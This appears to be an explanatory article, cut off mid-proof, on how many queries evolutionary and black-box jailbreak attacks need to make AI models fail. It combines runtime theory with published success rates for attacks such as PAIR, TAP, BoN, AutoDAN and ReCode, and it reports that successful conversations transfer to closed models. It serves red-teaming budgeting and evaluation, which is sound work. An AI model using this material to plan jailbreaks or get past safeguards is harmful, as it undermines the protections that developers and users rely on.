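# How many queries an evolutionary attack needs to find a failure in a deployed model: fitness-level and drift bounds, and what they imply for red-teaming budgets

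## What a red-teaming query budget is, and how an evolutionary search spends it

A red-teaming query budget is the number of inputs a tester may send to an AI model while looking for a failure. Red teaming is a loose term. In its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in controlled conditions and with the developer's help. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the narrower practice that many people in AI have in mind, in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, with changing strategies, to make it do that.

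Programs now do much of this prompting. Some use an evolutionary search, which changes an input at random, sends it to the model, keeps the change if a score does not fall, and repeats. In runtime analysis, a branch of theoretical computer science, researchers prove how many evaluations such a search needs on a given problem. A tester who could apply their theorems to a deployed model would know before starting roughly how many queries to pay for.

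### Queries, judges and costs

Testers and attackers often have only black-box access to a model, so they see its outputs, and sometimes scores, but not its weights or gradients. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a way to budget queries in this setting. Each harmful request on a test list gets at most $B$ queries. One query is one input sent to the target model and one output received, so a batch that returns several outputs counts as several queries. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, marks an output 1 if it fulfils the request and 0 otherwise. Querying stops for a request at the first 1. The attack success rate at budget $B$, or ASR@B, is the share of requests that reach a 1 within $B$ queries.

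He and colleagues prefer queries to computation as the unit because every black-box attack has to query its target, while only some attacks use a helper model. Queries are also scarce, because providers limit request rates and suspend accounts. Anyone can count queries, but outsiders can only guess how much computation a closed model uses. Calls to an attacker's own helper model are counted separately.

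A success rate means little without its query budget $B$, because an attack that outperforms another at five queries can do worse than it at a hundred. The rate is also specific to one combination of attacker, target and judge, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) sets up its measurements this way.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation has blurred the line between red teaming and benchmarking, but the difference still matters for budgets. A benchmark fixes the number of runs in advance. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of the coding agent that runs each of 122 prompts ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs whatever the model does. In a search, each input depends on earlier outputs, and the number of queries is one of the results.

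The price of a query varies widely. *FlipJev* (2026) reports searches against Jev, a model that answers typed questions about a document with probabilities. In those searches, 47,183 queries cost 2.48 US dollars and would take about 45 minutes at the observed rate of about 65,000 an hour. A large model that writes long answers or operates tools costs far more per query, and a judge may have to read every output.

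### The simplest evolutionary search

Theorists usually begin with the (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child. Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, define it on strings of $n$ bits. With a stopping rule for red teaming, it looks like this:

```
x ← random string of n bits; query the target with x; t ← 1
while no output so far counts as a failure:
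    y ← copy of x, each bit flipped independently with probability 1/n
    query the target with y; t ← t + 1
    if fitness(y) ≥ fitness(x): x ← y
return T = t
```

The mutation operator is the rule that makes $y$ from $x$, and the fitness is the score that the search tries to raise. On average one bit flips per step. Exactly one bit flips in about 37 percent of steps and two bits in about 18 percent. In another 37 percent no bits flip, so the child is identical to its parent. If the target always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can look up the parent's result in a log instead of repeating the query, and so needs to send only about 63 of every 100 queries counted in a theorem. If the target's outputs vary, repeating the query gives a fresh sample and may be worthwhile.

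Any number of bits can flip, so every string has some chance of being the next child. The search can therefore always escape from a string that is better than all its immediate neighbours, though this may take a very long time.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how real attacks implement these parts. Typical examples are GenAttack, which targets image classifiers, and AutoDAN, which targets language models.

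| Part of the search | Theory | Image classifier (GenAttack) | Language model (AutoDAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | $n$ bits | a pattern of changes to the image | a prompt |
| Mutation | each bit flips with probability $1/n$ | random alterations to that pattern | changes of wording, some by a helper language model |
| Fitness | a defined function $f$ | log odds of the wrong class that the attacker wants | likelihood of a chosen response |
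| Failure | the optimum of $f$ | that wrong class comes out on top | an output that the judge counts as a breach |

Both attacks keep a population of candidates instead of a single parent, which affects how queries are counted. *Running-time Analysis of ($\mu+\lambda$) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation* (2025), for example, measures the hitting time in iterations, and an algorithm that makes 50 children per iteration uses 50 queries in each. The (1+1) EA uses one query per iteration, plus one to score the starting string.

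The search ends when the judge finds a failure, and until then it uses the fitness to choose which input to mutate next. AutoDAN computes its fitness from the probabilities of individual tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). When a deployed model returns only text, the searcher has to compute a score from that text, for instance by asking a judge model to grade it on a scale from refusal to full compliance. If the searcher gets only a yes or no from the judge, every input short of a failure has fitness zero, so the fitness can't guide the choice of which one to mutate. Lehre and Oliveto call the corresponding test function Needle, after the needle in the haystack.

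The fitness landscape consists of the inputs, their fitness values and the moves between inputs that a single mutation can make. It therefore depends on the mutation operator as well as the model. If two testers attack the same model with the same score, but one swaps single words and the other rewrites whole paragraphs, they are searching different landscapes and should expect different query counts.

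### The hitting time

The hitting time $T$ is the number of queries up to and including the first one that produces a failure:

$$T = \min\{t \ge 1 : G(y_t) = 1\},$$

where $y_t$ is the output of query $t$ and $G$ is the judge's verdict. $T$ is random because the starting string and the mutations are random. Language models usually add randomness of their own, since the same input can produce different outputs, and a judge that is itself a language model may add more.

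Repetition alone can greatly raise an attack's success rate. Staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to make an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. With an independent 57 percent chance on every attempt, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average reached only 80 percent because some attacks were much harder than others, so an average $T$ over a mixed set of requests can be badly misleading.

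Lehre and Oliveto distinguish the expected time $E[T]$ from the probability $\Pr(T \le B)$ that the search succeeds within $B$ steps. Suppose 99 runs in 100 find a failure after ten queries and the other takes a million. The mean is about 10,000 queries, yet a budget of ten is enough 99 times in 100. Most classical theorems bound the mean, but ASR@B estimates the probability of success within the budget, averaged over the requests on the list.

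Proving such a bound requires a measure of how far the search still has to go, called the potential, which need not equal the fitness. *Drift Analysis* (Lengler, 2018) in effect gives the example of a function in which the first bit is worth $n-1$ points and every other bit is worth one. The strings 1000…0 and 0111…1 both score $n-1$, but the optimum is all ones, so the first string needs $n-1$ flips to reach it and the second needs only one. A good potential is therefore smaller for the second string. The search itself does not use the potential, which appears only in the proof. Drift theorems, collected in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024), turn the potential's expected decrease per step into a bound on $E[T]$.

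### Three questions that a budget can answer

Budgets serve at least three purposes, and a number that is right for one of them can be useless for another.

A tester may assume that a failure exists and want to know how many queries it takes to find it. This assumption is often realistic. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. The tester needs an upper bound on $T$ to guarantee that a budget is enough. If a theorem gives $E[T] \le 2{,}000$, Markov's inequality limits the chance of needing more than $B$ queries to $2{,}000/B$, so 20,000 queries find the failure with probability at least 90 percent. The true time could be far shorter, so this budget may be larger than necessary, but it is not too small for that probability.

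A defender wants to know how many queries an attacker must make, which requires a lower bound that holds for every algorithm the attacker might use. A lower bound for the (1+1) EA applies only to attackers who run the (1+1) EA. An upper bound doesn't help, because even if one attack succeeds within 2,000 queries, a better one might need only 20.

Even a lower bound over all algorithms makes sense only if the attacker does not already know the optimum, because for any fixed function some algorithm submits the optimum as its first query. Theorists therefore hide the optimum. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) turns each test function into a class of functions with optima in different places, and an algorithm may not depend on which one it faces. Real attackers often know more. In CAISI's agent tests, the success rate rose from 11 percent with the strongest standard attack to 81 percent with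 attacks that red teamers had developed for that model, measured on tasks they had held back during development. In the competition, some families of attack that worked on one model also worked on others. An attacker can thus do most of the searching on one model and use very few queries on the next, and a lower bound that assumes the attacker knows nothing about the optimum does not apply to that second model.

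The remaining purpose is to interpret a clean run, in which $B$ queries produce no failure. Standard statistics can do this for a fixed list of independent prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the harm rate for prompts drawn in the same way is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. The calculation does not apply to an evolutionary search, because its inputs descend from earlier ones and so are not independent. Kaur treats an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, however many queries it contains.

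A clean campaign, meaning one that reports no failure, is good evidence that a model is acceptable if the same campaign would probably have found a failure in an unsafe model and would probably not have reported one in an acceptable model. Kaur's illustrative figures show how much the second condition matters. If a campaign reports a failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, one clean run divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it instead reports a failure in 85 percent of acceptable models, five independent clean runs together divide the odds by less than eight.

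In the example with 20,000 queries, the upper bound $E[T] \le 2{,}000$ implies that a clean run has probability at most 0.1 if the failure exists, compared with probability 1 if it does not exist and the judge raises no false alarms. A clean run therefore divides the odds that the failure exists by at least ten. If a strong lower bound shows that no search is likely to succeed within 20,000 queries even on a flawed model, then 20,000 clean queries are almost no evidence of safety.

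In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The weight of this clean-run claim depends on how likely the searches behind it were to find such a jailbreak, and on where they took place, because a clean result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat, using Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in February 2026 that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a setting where the model operated a graphical interface, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th.

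### From defined functions to deployed models

Runtime theorems are proved for defined mathematical functions, and the expected runtime can differ greatly between them. Three standard examples are OneMax, LeadingOnes and Jump. OneMax counts the ones in a string, and LeadingOnes counts only those before the first zero. Jump behaves like OneMax until the string is within $k$ bits of the optimum, where fitness falls as the string gets closer. *Agentic Algorithm Design* gives the expected runtime of the (1+1) EA as order $n \log n$ on OneMax, $n^2$ on LeadingOnes and $n^k$ on Jump. For $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 460, 10,000 and 1,000,000 queries, although the algorithm and string length are the same and each function has one optimum.

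Useful bounds on the number of queries depend on assumptions about the structure of the landscape. Without any, Lehre and Oliveto derive an upper bound of order $n^n$ that holds for every function on $n$ bits, and some functions do take that long. For 20 bits, this is about $10^{26}$ queries, while trying every string would take about a million.

Nobody has written down the fitness function of a deployed language model over its possible prompts. A tester who applies a theorem to such a model therefore assumes that the model, the score and the mutation operator together behave like some function the theorem covers, and this assumption may be wrong. Specialists have similar doubts about their own test problems. Liang and Li (2025), in *Multi-objective Pseudo Boolean Functions in Runtime Analysis*, find that the functions common in the theory of multi-objective search have artificial features,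 such as symmetric objectives, and may represent realistic cases poorly. *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) makes the same criticism of the synthetic suites that researchers use to compare evolutionary algorithms in experiments.

The theorems usually bound the time a search takes to reach the optimum, but a red-teaming run stops at the first failure, which may come much earlier. If the optimum is itself a failure, an upper bound also holds for the time to the first failure. A lower bound doesn't carry over, because the search may find another failure before it reaches the optimum.

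Testers need to check the remaining assumptions by measurement. Each position in a prompt can hold any of many thousands of tokens, not just 0 or 1 as in a bit string. The score may change when the tester sends the same input twice, and the provider may update the model during a run. But if a theorem assumes a certain chance of improvement at each score, a tester can compare that chance with how often mutations raised the score in a log of a few hundred queries before using the rest of the budget.

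## How black-box attacks search, and how many queries they have used

Few published attacks are as simple as the (1+1) EA, and some of the most successful ones do not work by improving a score. Runtime theorems mostly describe searches that keep good candidates and build on them. To judge whether one could apply to an attack, a tester has to know what the attack changes between queries, what feedback it uses and what it keeps.

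### Five kinds of search

The simplest attacks resample independently. Best-of-N (BoN) makes random changes to the characters of a harmful request and sends the result. If the output is not a failure, BoN starts again from the original request with new random changes, so it uses feedback only to decide when to stop. If each query on a request independently finds a failure with the same probability $p$, the expected hitting time is $1/p$ queries.

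A single-parent search repeatedly mutates the best candidate it has found so far. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this structure to find small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Each step recolours a square at a random position, and the attack keeps the new image if the classifier's margin in favour of the correct class has shrunk. This is close to the (1+1) EA, with two differences that affect query counts. Square Attack rejects ties, so on a plateau it keeps the same image until a single step finds an improvement, while the (1+1) EA can move between equally good candidates. Square Attack also shrinks the squares on a schedule fitted to the planned budget, so the first 1,000 queries of a run planned for 10,000 differ from a run planned for 1,000.

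Other attacks keep a population and combine its members. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) keeps six altered images at a time. To make a child, it picks two parents, favouring the fitter ones, takes each feature of the image from one parent or the other (crossover), and sometimes adds random noise. The best candidate always survives. AutoDAN evolves prompts in a similar way. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoCo-EA* that element-by-element crossover of two working perturbations tends to produce a child that no longer works. Their replacement needs the model's gradients, so a black-box attacker cannot use it.

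Rainbow Teaming sorts prompts into a grid of categories and keeps an archive of the best one in each cell, because it is designed to find many kinds of failure and not just the first. GPTFuzzer keeps a less structured pool of prompt templates. It chooses the next template to mutate by balancing those that have scored well against those it has rarely tried.

In the remaining attacks, an attacker model guides the search. In PAIR, this model receives the target's last response and writes a new prompt. TAP grows a tree of such prompts and prunes the weak branches. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker model draws on a stored library of strategies; despite its name, the attack is not a genetic algorithm. In ReNeLLM, the attacker model rewrites the request, and a filter checks each rewrite before the attack sends it to the target.

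| Search structure | Example | What changes | Feedback | What the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | BoN | characters of the original request | the judge's yes or no, used only for stopping | nothing |
| One parent with mutation | Square Attack | one square of the image | class scores | the better of parent and child |
| Population with crossover | GenAttack, AutoDAN | mixtures of two parents, altered again | class or token probabilities | the fittest candidates and their children |
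| Archive of diverse candidates | Rainbow Teaming | stored prompts | a score and a category | the best prompt in each category |
| Attacker model | PAIR, TAP | the whole prompt | the target's responses | earlier attempts, or the best branches |

Many attacks mix these structures. For example, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both use a language model as their mutation operator. Dong and colleagues point out that studies often vary the representation, fitness, feedback and budget at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the evolutionary part contributes.

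### Query counts for image classifiers

The early counts come from image classifiers. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 candidates and makes 400 children, without crossover, in each of up to 100 generations. A child replaces its own parent if it is fitter. A full run uses about 40,000 queries, and the averages for four networks ranged from 12,400 to 25,600 queries per attack.

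It is not clear how much of the attack's success came from selection. Random one-pixel changes fooled one network on 49.7 percent of images, compared with 68.7 percent for the evolutionary attack. On another network the gap was much wider, 15.6 against 63.5 percent. Su and colleagues say that both methods used the same number of evaluations, but they also describe the random search as 100 tries per image. If the random search did use only 100 tries, it fooled the first network on almost half the images with fewer queries than the evolutionary attack needs to score its starting population.

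GenAttack needed far fewer queries to make a classifier output one particular wrong class: a median of 804 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 11,081 on the larger images of ImageNet. The ImageNet median was 97,493 before Alzantot and colleagues shrank the search space and let the mutation settings adapt. They chose a population of six because larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries. Against a defence that randomly alters the image before classifying it, they queried every candidate 32 times to get a stable score, which brought the median to about 188,000.

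Square Attack has the easier task of producing any wrong class. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it needed on average 197, 73 and 31 queries on three ImageNet models. On the third model the median was 1, so the striped pattern the attack starts from was often enough to cause an error. When Andriushchenko and colleagues made the mutation operator change scattered pixels instead of a square and left everything else the same, the average on the second model rose from 73 to 339.

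More recent work attacks classifiers that return only a label. An attacker can get an image misclassified by changing it enough, so the aim is to find the smallest change that works. Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, allow 30,000 queries per image. Their attack keeps a population of about 23. While the population is far from the boundary between two labels, the attack queries only the candidate closest to the original image. Later it queries about 30 percent of the population, and near the boundary it queries all of it. The same budget therefore allows 80 percent more generations, and population size times generations no longer equals the number of queries.

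It is still unclear whether attacks that keep a population use queries better than attacks that keep one parent. On all seven ImageNet networks, the population-based attack by Duwe and colleagues found smaller changes over the run than a one-parent attack from the same family of algorithms. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the one-parent attack did better on three of four networks.

### Eleven attacks on language models with the same budget

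Papers on language models usually give each attack its own budget, so their success rates are hard to compare. He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 queries per request. They used 200 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench and five targets: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The targets ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make the same input always give the same output, so variety had to come from the prompts. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, was the judge. Attacks that needed a helper model used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

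Three of the attacks are fixed lists of five or eight templates. They stop when the list runs out, so the table gives their success rate after the whole list instead of an average number of calls.

| Attack | Structure | ASR@100, average over targets (%) | Lowest and highest target (%) | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | attacker model | 98.7 | 97.0–99.5 | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 90.7 | 83.5–96.0 | – |
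| CipherChat | 5 templates | 88.5 | 76.5–96.0 | – |
| BoN | independent resampling | 81.3 | 54.5–96.0 | 42.5 |
| TAP | attacker model | 70.3 | 22.5–94.5 | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | archive | 65.9 | 0.0–98.0 | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | attacker model | 61.7 | 16.0–92.0 | 51.2 |
| PAIR | attacker model | 60.8 | 30.5–79.5 | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | pool of templates | 43.7 | 15.0–82.5 | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | population with crossover | 27.7 | 11.0–37.5 | 80.4 |
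| DeepInception | 8 templates | 24.1 | 0.0–56.5 | – |

BoN doesn't use the results of its failed queries, yet it beat every attack that uses a helper model except ReNeLLM. AutoDAN, the closest of the 11 to a textbook genetic algorithm, did worst of the attacks that search. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against modelling attacks as steady progress towards a failure.

But the AutoDAN result is weaker evidence about genetic search in general than it seems. He et al. ran it for eight generations of ten prompts each, only about 80 candidates. Because attacks in their protocol see only responses, AutoDAN presumably also lacked the token probabilities it normally uses to compute fitness. Its results also depended heavily on the helper model. Replacing Qwen with Mistral-7B-Instruct raised AutoDAN's average from 27.7 to 49.0 percent, while no other attack with a helper model moved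 by more than 5.1 points. On a second benchmark, the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, the same swap lowered AutoDAN's average from 44.2 to 36.8 percent.

Rainbow Teaming's average depends heavily on one target, gpt-oss-120b. The method failed on all 200 requests against that model, although it succeeded on 47 percent of the JailbreakBench requests with the same target and helper. On the other four targets it averaged 82.4 percent, about the same as BoN's 83.9. AutoDAN-Turbo did badly on both gpt-oss models. He and colleagues suggest that these models' very uniform refusals gave it little feedback. Its warm-up phase also counted toward the 100 queries, though an attacker with many requests might be able to spread the warm-up queries across them.

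The table leaves out some of the work behind these attacks. CodeAttack reaches 90.7 percent with at most eight queries per request, but someone first had to write its templates and find out that they work. ReNeLLM does much of its work before it queries the target. On JailbreakBench, with the smaller Llama model as target, it reached a 60 percent success rate with one query per request and an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed 13 queries to reach the same rate, but only 7.1 attacker calls. PAIR could therefore be cheaper for a tester who pays for both models.

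He and colleagues then built their own attack, ReCode. In each attempt, an attacker model rewrites the original request once and the attack adds random transformations. Failed attempts don't influence later ones, so ReCode also resamples independently, but from a better distribution of prompts. The researchers tested it on the JailbreakBench requests, with 20 queries per request and GPT-4o as the judge. ReCode succeeded on 85 percent of requests against GPT-5, 80 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while BoN succeeded on 7, 2 and 12 percent. Plain resampling therefore looks much weaker against these newer models, at least at 20 queries. Neither attack learns from its failures, so the gap between them comes from the prompts they sample.

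### Rankings change with the budget

Against the smaller Llama model on HarmBench, TAP succeeds on 60.5 percent of requests after five queries, and BoN on 43.5 percent. After 100 queries, BoN leads by 96.0 percent to 91.5, a gap of only nine requests out of 200. He et al. estimated the uncertainty by resampling the list of requests, and found that the intervals of some attacks overlap at some budgets. These intervals don't include the variation from rerunning the attacks.

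The JailbreakBench results are better evidence for the reversal, because they average over all five targets. TAP leads 36.4 percent to 27.2 percent at five queries, the two tie at 59.6 percent at 30, and BoN leads 78.6 percent to 71.6 percent at 100. A plausible explanation is that TAP's attacker model produces its most effective prompts first and then starts to repeat itself, while BoN's random changes keep producing new prompts. The reversal does not happen on every target. On GPT-4o, TAP still led on HarmBench after 100 queries, 85.0 percent to 54.5 percent.

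### Why average query counts come out too low

The last column of the table is easy to misread as the mean hitting time. When a run fails, He and colleagues enter it as 100 queries, however many more it would have needed. The column therefore estimates the mean of $\min(T, B)$ with $B = 100$:

$$E[\min(T,B)] = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} \Pr(T > b) = B - \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} \Pr(T \le b).$$

This is the area above the success curve up to the budget, so it adds no information to the curve. To get $E[T]$, the first sum would have to continue beyond $B$, where there are no data. Statisticians call runs that reach $B$ without a success censored.

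For AutoDAN, 72.3 percent of the runs are censored. If each of them would have succeeded after 1,000 queries, the mean of $T$ would be about 731, not 80.4. If some could never succeed, the mean would be infinite. Even ReNeLLM's mean of 3.9 would rise to about 16 if the 1.3 percent of runs that failed had needed 1,000 queries each. Censoring can only lower the measured average, so an average below a theorem's upper bound on $E[T]$ does not support the theorem.

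Averages over successful runs alone are worse, and the image papers usually report these. With a success rate $s$ and average target calls $a$, the mean over successes is

$$\frac{a - B(1-s)}{s}.$$

This average is 29 queries for both AutoDAN and BoN, although BoN succeeds almost three times as often. For GPTFuzzer it is 14, which makes GPTFuzzer look twice as fast as BoN. An attack that fails on all the hard requests gets a misleadingly low average, because only the easy requests are counted.

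Andriushchenko and colleagues found this effect in their own results. In one comparison, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and a rival, SimBA, 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5 percent of the images and Square Attack on 7.1 percent. On the images where all the attacks succeeded, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

A simple correction is to divide total queries by total successes, which estimates the mean of $T$ if every query has the same chance of success on every request. For BoN on JailbreakBench that gives $46.4 / 0.786 \approx 59$ queries. With a mean of 59, the attack should succeed within five queries on only about 8 percent of requests, but it did so on 27 percent. The assumption fails because, as in CAISI's agent tests, the requests vary too much in difficulty for a single success probability to describe them all.

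The definition also sets a minimum for any published average, because failed runs alone contribute $B(1-s)$. In the JailbreakBench runs with the Mistral helper, He and colleagues report that GPTFuzzer had a 3 percent success rate against gpt-oss-120b and averaged 61.4 calls, but the failed runs alone should contribute 97. Either the figure is a misprint, or some runs stopped early and were counted in the average at fewer than 100 calls. The figures in the table above all meet this minimum.

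### Success after 10, 50 and 100 attempts

A success curve avoids these problems because it shows what happened within each budget and requires no assumption about runs that would have taken longer. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) gives such curves for an evolutionary attack on four open-weight models, using 50 HarmBench requests. The attack evolves simulated conversations and sends each one to the target as a single query. An attacker model writes new conversations after seeing up to two earlier ones, chosen mostly from the high scorers, with their scores and the judge's reasons. The pool keeps every conversation the judge has scored, including failures.

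The judge grades outputs from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. A run ends at the first score of 5 or after 100 attempts. The paper's "ASR@4" is the share of requests that reach a score of at least 4, not the share that succeed within four attempts.

| Target | Score of at least 4, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts (%) | Score of 5, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts (%) |
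|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 62 / 88 / 94 |
| llama3.1-70B | 96 / 100 / 100 | 36 / 68 / 90 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76 / 96 / 100 | 48 / 78 / 90 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40 / 74 / 90 | 28 / 46 / 72 |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that returns diminish quickly and that attempts beyond 50 add little. This is right for most of the table, but not for gpt-oss-120B, the hardest target, under the stricter criterion of a score of 5. The share of its requests that reached this score rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts and by another 26 between 50 and 100. A tester who stopped at 50 would have missed more than a third of the complete failures that the search found by 100. The budget therefore depends partly on the required severity. On llama3.1-70B, ten attempts are nearly enough for a score of 4 but far too few for a score of 5.

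These curves probably make the attack look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose its five types of mutation from nine that they compared in preliminary runs, and the 100 attempts do not include the queries used in those runs. The same judge guides the search and decides whether it succeeded, so the search can drift towards outputs that this judge overrates. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, is also one of the four targets.

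Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface showed a similar rise with repeated attempts.

All these curves count queries to the model that the search runs against. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 conversations that had worked against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to closed models. The conversations succeeded 70 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.7, using one query each on the new target.

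## Computing an upper bound from fitness levels and drift

A success curve covers only the budgets that a tester has already tested. A tester can compute an upper bound on $E[T]$ before running the attack if they can say how likely a single mutation is to make progress at each stage of the search. Two standard methods turn these probabilities into a number of queries. The fitness-level method adds up the expected waiting times at each stage, while drift theorems divide the distance to a failure by the expected progress per mutation. Both count mutations, so the query that scores the starting string adds one to each theoretical figure below.

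### Adding up waiting times

Sort all inputs into levels $A_1, \dots, A_m$ by fitness, so that every input in a higher level scores better than every input in a lower one, and let the top level contain only failures. Suppose the search never drops to a lower level. Suppose also that from any input in $A_i$, whatever happened before, the next query reaches a higher level with probability at least $p_i$. Then

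$$E[T] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

The proof takes one level at a time. The chance that the search is still in level $i$ after $k$ queries there is at most $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected number of queries it spends there is at most $\sum_{k \ge 0} (1-p_i)^k = 1/p_i$. The search cannot return to a level it has left, and a level it skips takes no queries, so the expected total is at most the sum of $1/p_i$ over all levels below the top. Sudholt (2018), in *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time*, states the theorem for any search whose best fitness never falls, and tightens it by starting the sum at the level where the search begins.

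If the only feedback is the judge's yes or no, there are two levels and the sum is $1/p_1$, the same formula as for independent resampling. A graded score helps when it splits one tiny chance into several larger ones. Suppose a failure needs three particular changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance per query. If the score rises after each change and the search keeps it, the bound is 300 queries. If the score stays flat until all three are in place, and the search has to make them in a single mutation, the chance is about one in a million per query. Needle and Jump are hard because they lack these intermediate rises where the search needs them.

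The condition on $p_i$ must hold for every input in the level. Suppose nine in ten of those inputs improve with probability 1/20, and the rest with probability 1/5,000. Then $p_i$ is 1/5,000, and this level alone adds 5,000 queries to the bound. An average improvement rate taken from a log of mutations would hide the inputs that rarely improve.

### OneMax and LeadingOnes with 50 bits

On OneMax, the fitness is the number of correct bits. If $i$ bits are correct, each of the $n-i$ wrong bits flips while all others stay put with probability $\frac1n(1-\frac1n)^{n-1}$, which is at least $1/(en)$. Any of these events raises the fitness, and no two can happen at once, so $p_i \ge (n-i)/(en)$, as *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) also has it. The bound is therefore

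$$E[T] \le en\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n\right),$$

or about 612 queries for $n = 50$.

The last five bits account for half of the bound, because improvements take longer to find as fewer bits remain wrong. With all 50 bits wrong, the (1+1) EA needs at most about three queries to find an improvement, but with one bit wrong it may need 136. If the judge already counts a string with 45 correct bits as a failure, the bound falls to about 300. A small change in what counts as a failure can therefore halve the budget, even though the landscape is the same.

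On LeadingOnes, the fitness is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one. To improve from fitness $i$, a mutation has to flip the first wrong bit and keep the $i$ bits before it unchanged, which has probability $\frac1n(1-\frac1n)^i \ge 1/(en)$. Each of the $n$ levels therefore takes at most $en$ queries on average, so the bound on the expected total is $en^2$, about 6,800 for $n = 50$.

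For this function the exact answer is known. Kötzing derives it from a version of the theorem that multiplies each waiting time by the probability $v_i$ that the search visits the level at all. The bits behind the first wrong one have never affected the fitness, so each is still correct with probability one half. When the search fixes the first wrong bit, it often gets the next one or two for free, and it visits each level with probability only 1/2. For the usual mutation rate,

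$$E[T] = \frac12 \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{n}{(1-1/n)^i},$$

which is about 2,140 at $n = 50$. The simple bound is thus three times too high. Half of the levels never cost anything, and at low fitness there are few bits that a mutation must avoid, so the early levels are easier than $1/(en)$ suggests.

The two functions describe different kinds of attack. Sudholt calls OneMax a test of hill climbing with the best possible hints. It would fit an attack made of many edits that each help independently. An attack on an image classifier comes close if each of 50 patches can shift the classifier's margin regardless of what the other patches contain. The patches need not matter equally, because Kötzing reports that the expected time of the (1+1) EA is $en\ln n$, up to lower-order terms, for every linear function, meaning every weighted sum of the bits with non-zero weights.

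LeadingOnes would fit an attack in which edits help only in a fixed order. A tester might give an agent a malicious task of several steps and score each attempt by how many steps the agent completes before it first refuses. An edit that would overcome a refusal at step four does not raise the score while the agent still refuses at step two. With 50 bits, the bound for such an attack is eleven times the OneMax bound, though both searches must set the same number of bits and get a graded score.

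Both problems are harder for prompts than for bit strings. Suppose each position can hold any of $k$ tokens, only one of which is right, and mutation replaces a token with a random different one. The right change is then $k-1$ times less likely than with bits, and the bounds grow by the same factor. With 50 positions and 1,000 possible tokens, even the OneMax bound exceeds 600,000 queries. An attack could need far fewer if its mutation operator proposes sensible words, or if many different tokens work against the target.

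### Dividing a distance by a speed

Fitness levels cannot describe a search that sometimes loses ground. Drift theorems can, because they need progress only on average. Let $X_t \ge 0$ be the potential after $t$ mutations, with $X_t = 0$ exactly when the search has found a failure. The additive drift theorem says that if

$$E[X_t - X_{t+1} \mid X_t = s] \ge \delta > 0$$

for every time $t$ and every positive value $s$ that the potential can take, then

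$$E[T] \le \frac{E[X_0]}{\delta}.$$

Lengler gives a short proof. Since only the time of the first failure matters, let the potential stay at 0 from then on. At time $t$ the search is still running with probability $\Pr(T > t)$, and in that case the potential falls by at least $\delta$ on average. Hence

$$E[X_t] - E[X_{t+1}] \ge \delta \Pr(T > t).$$

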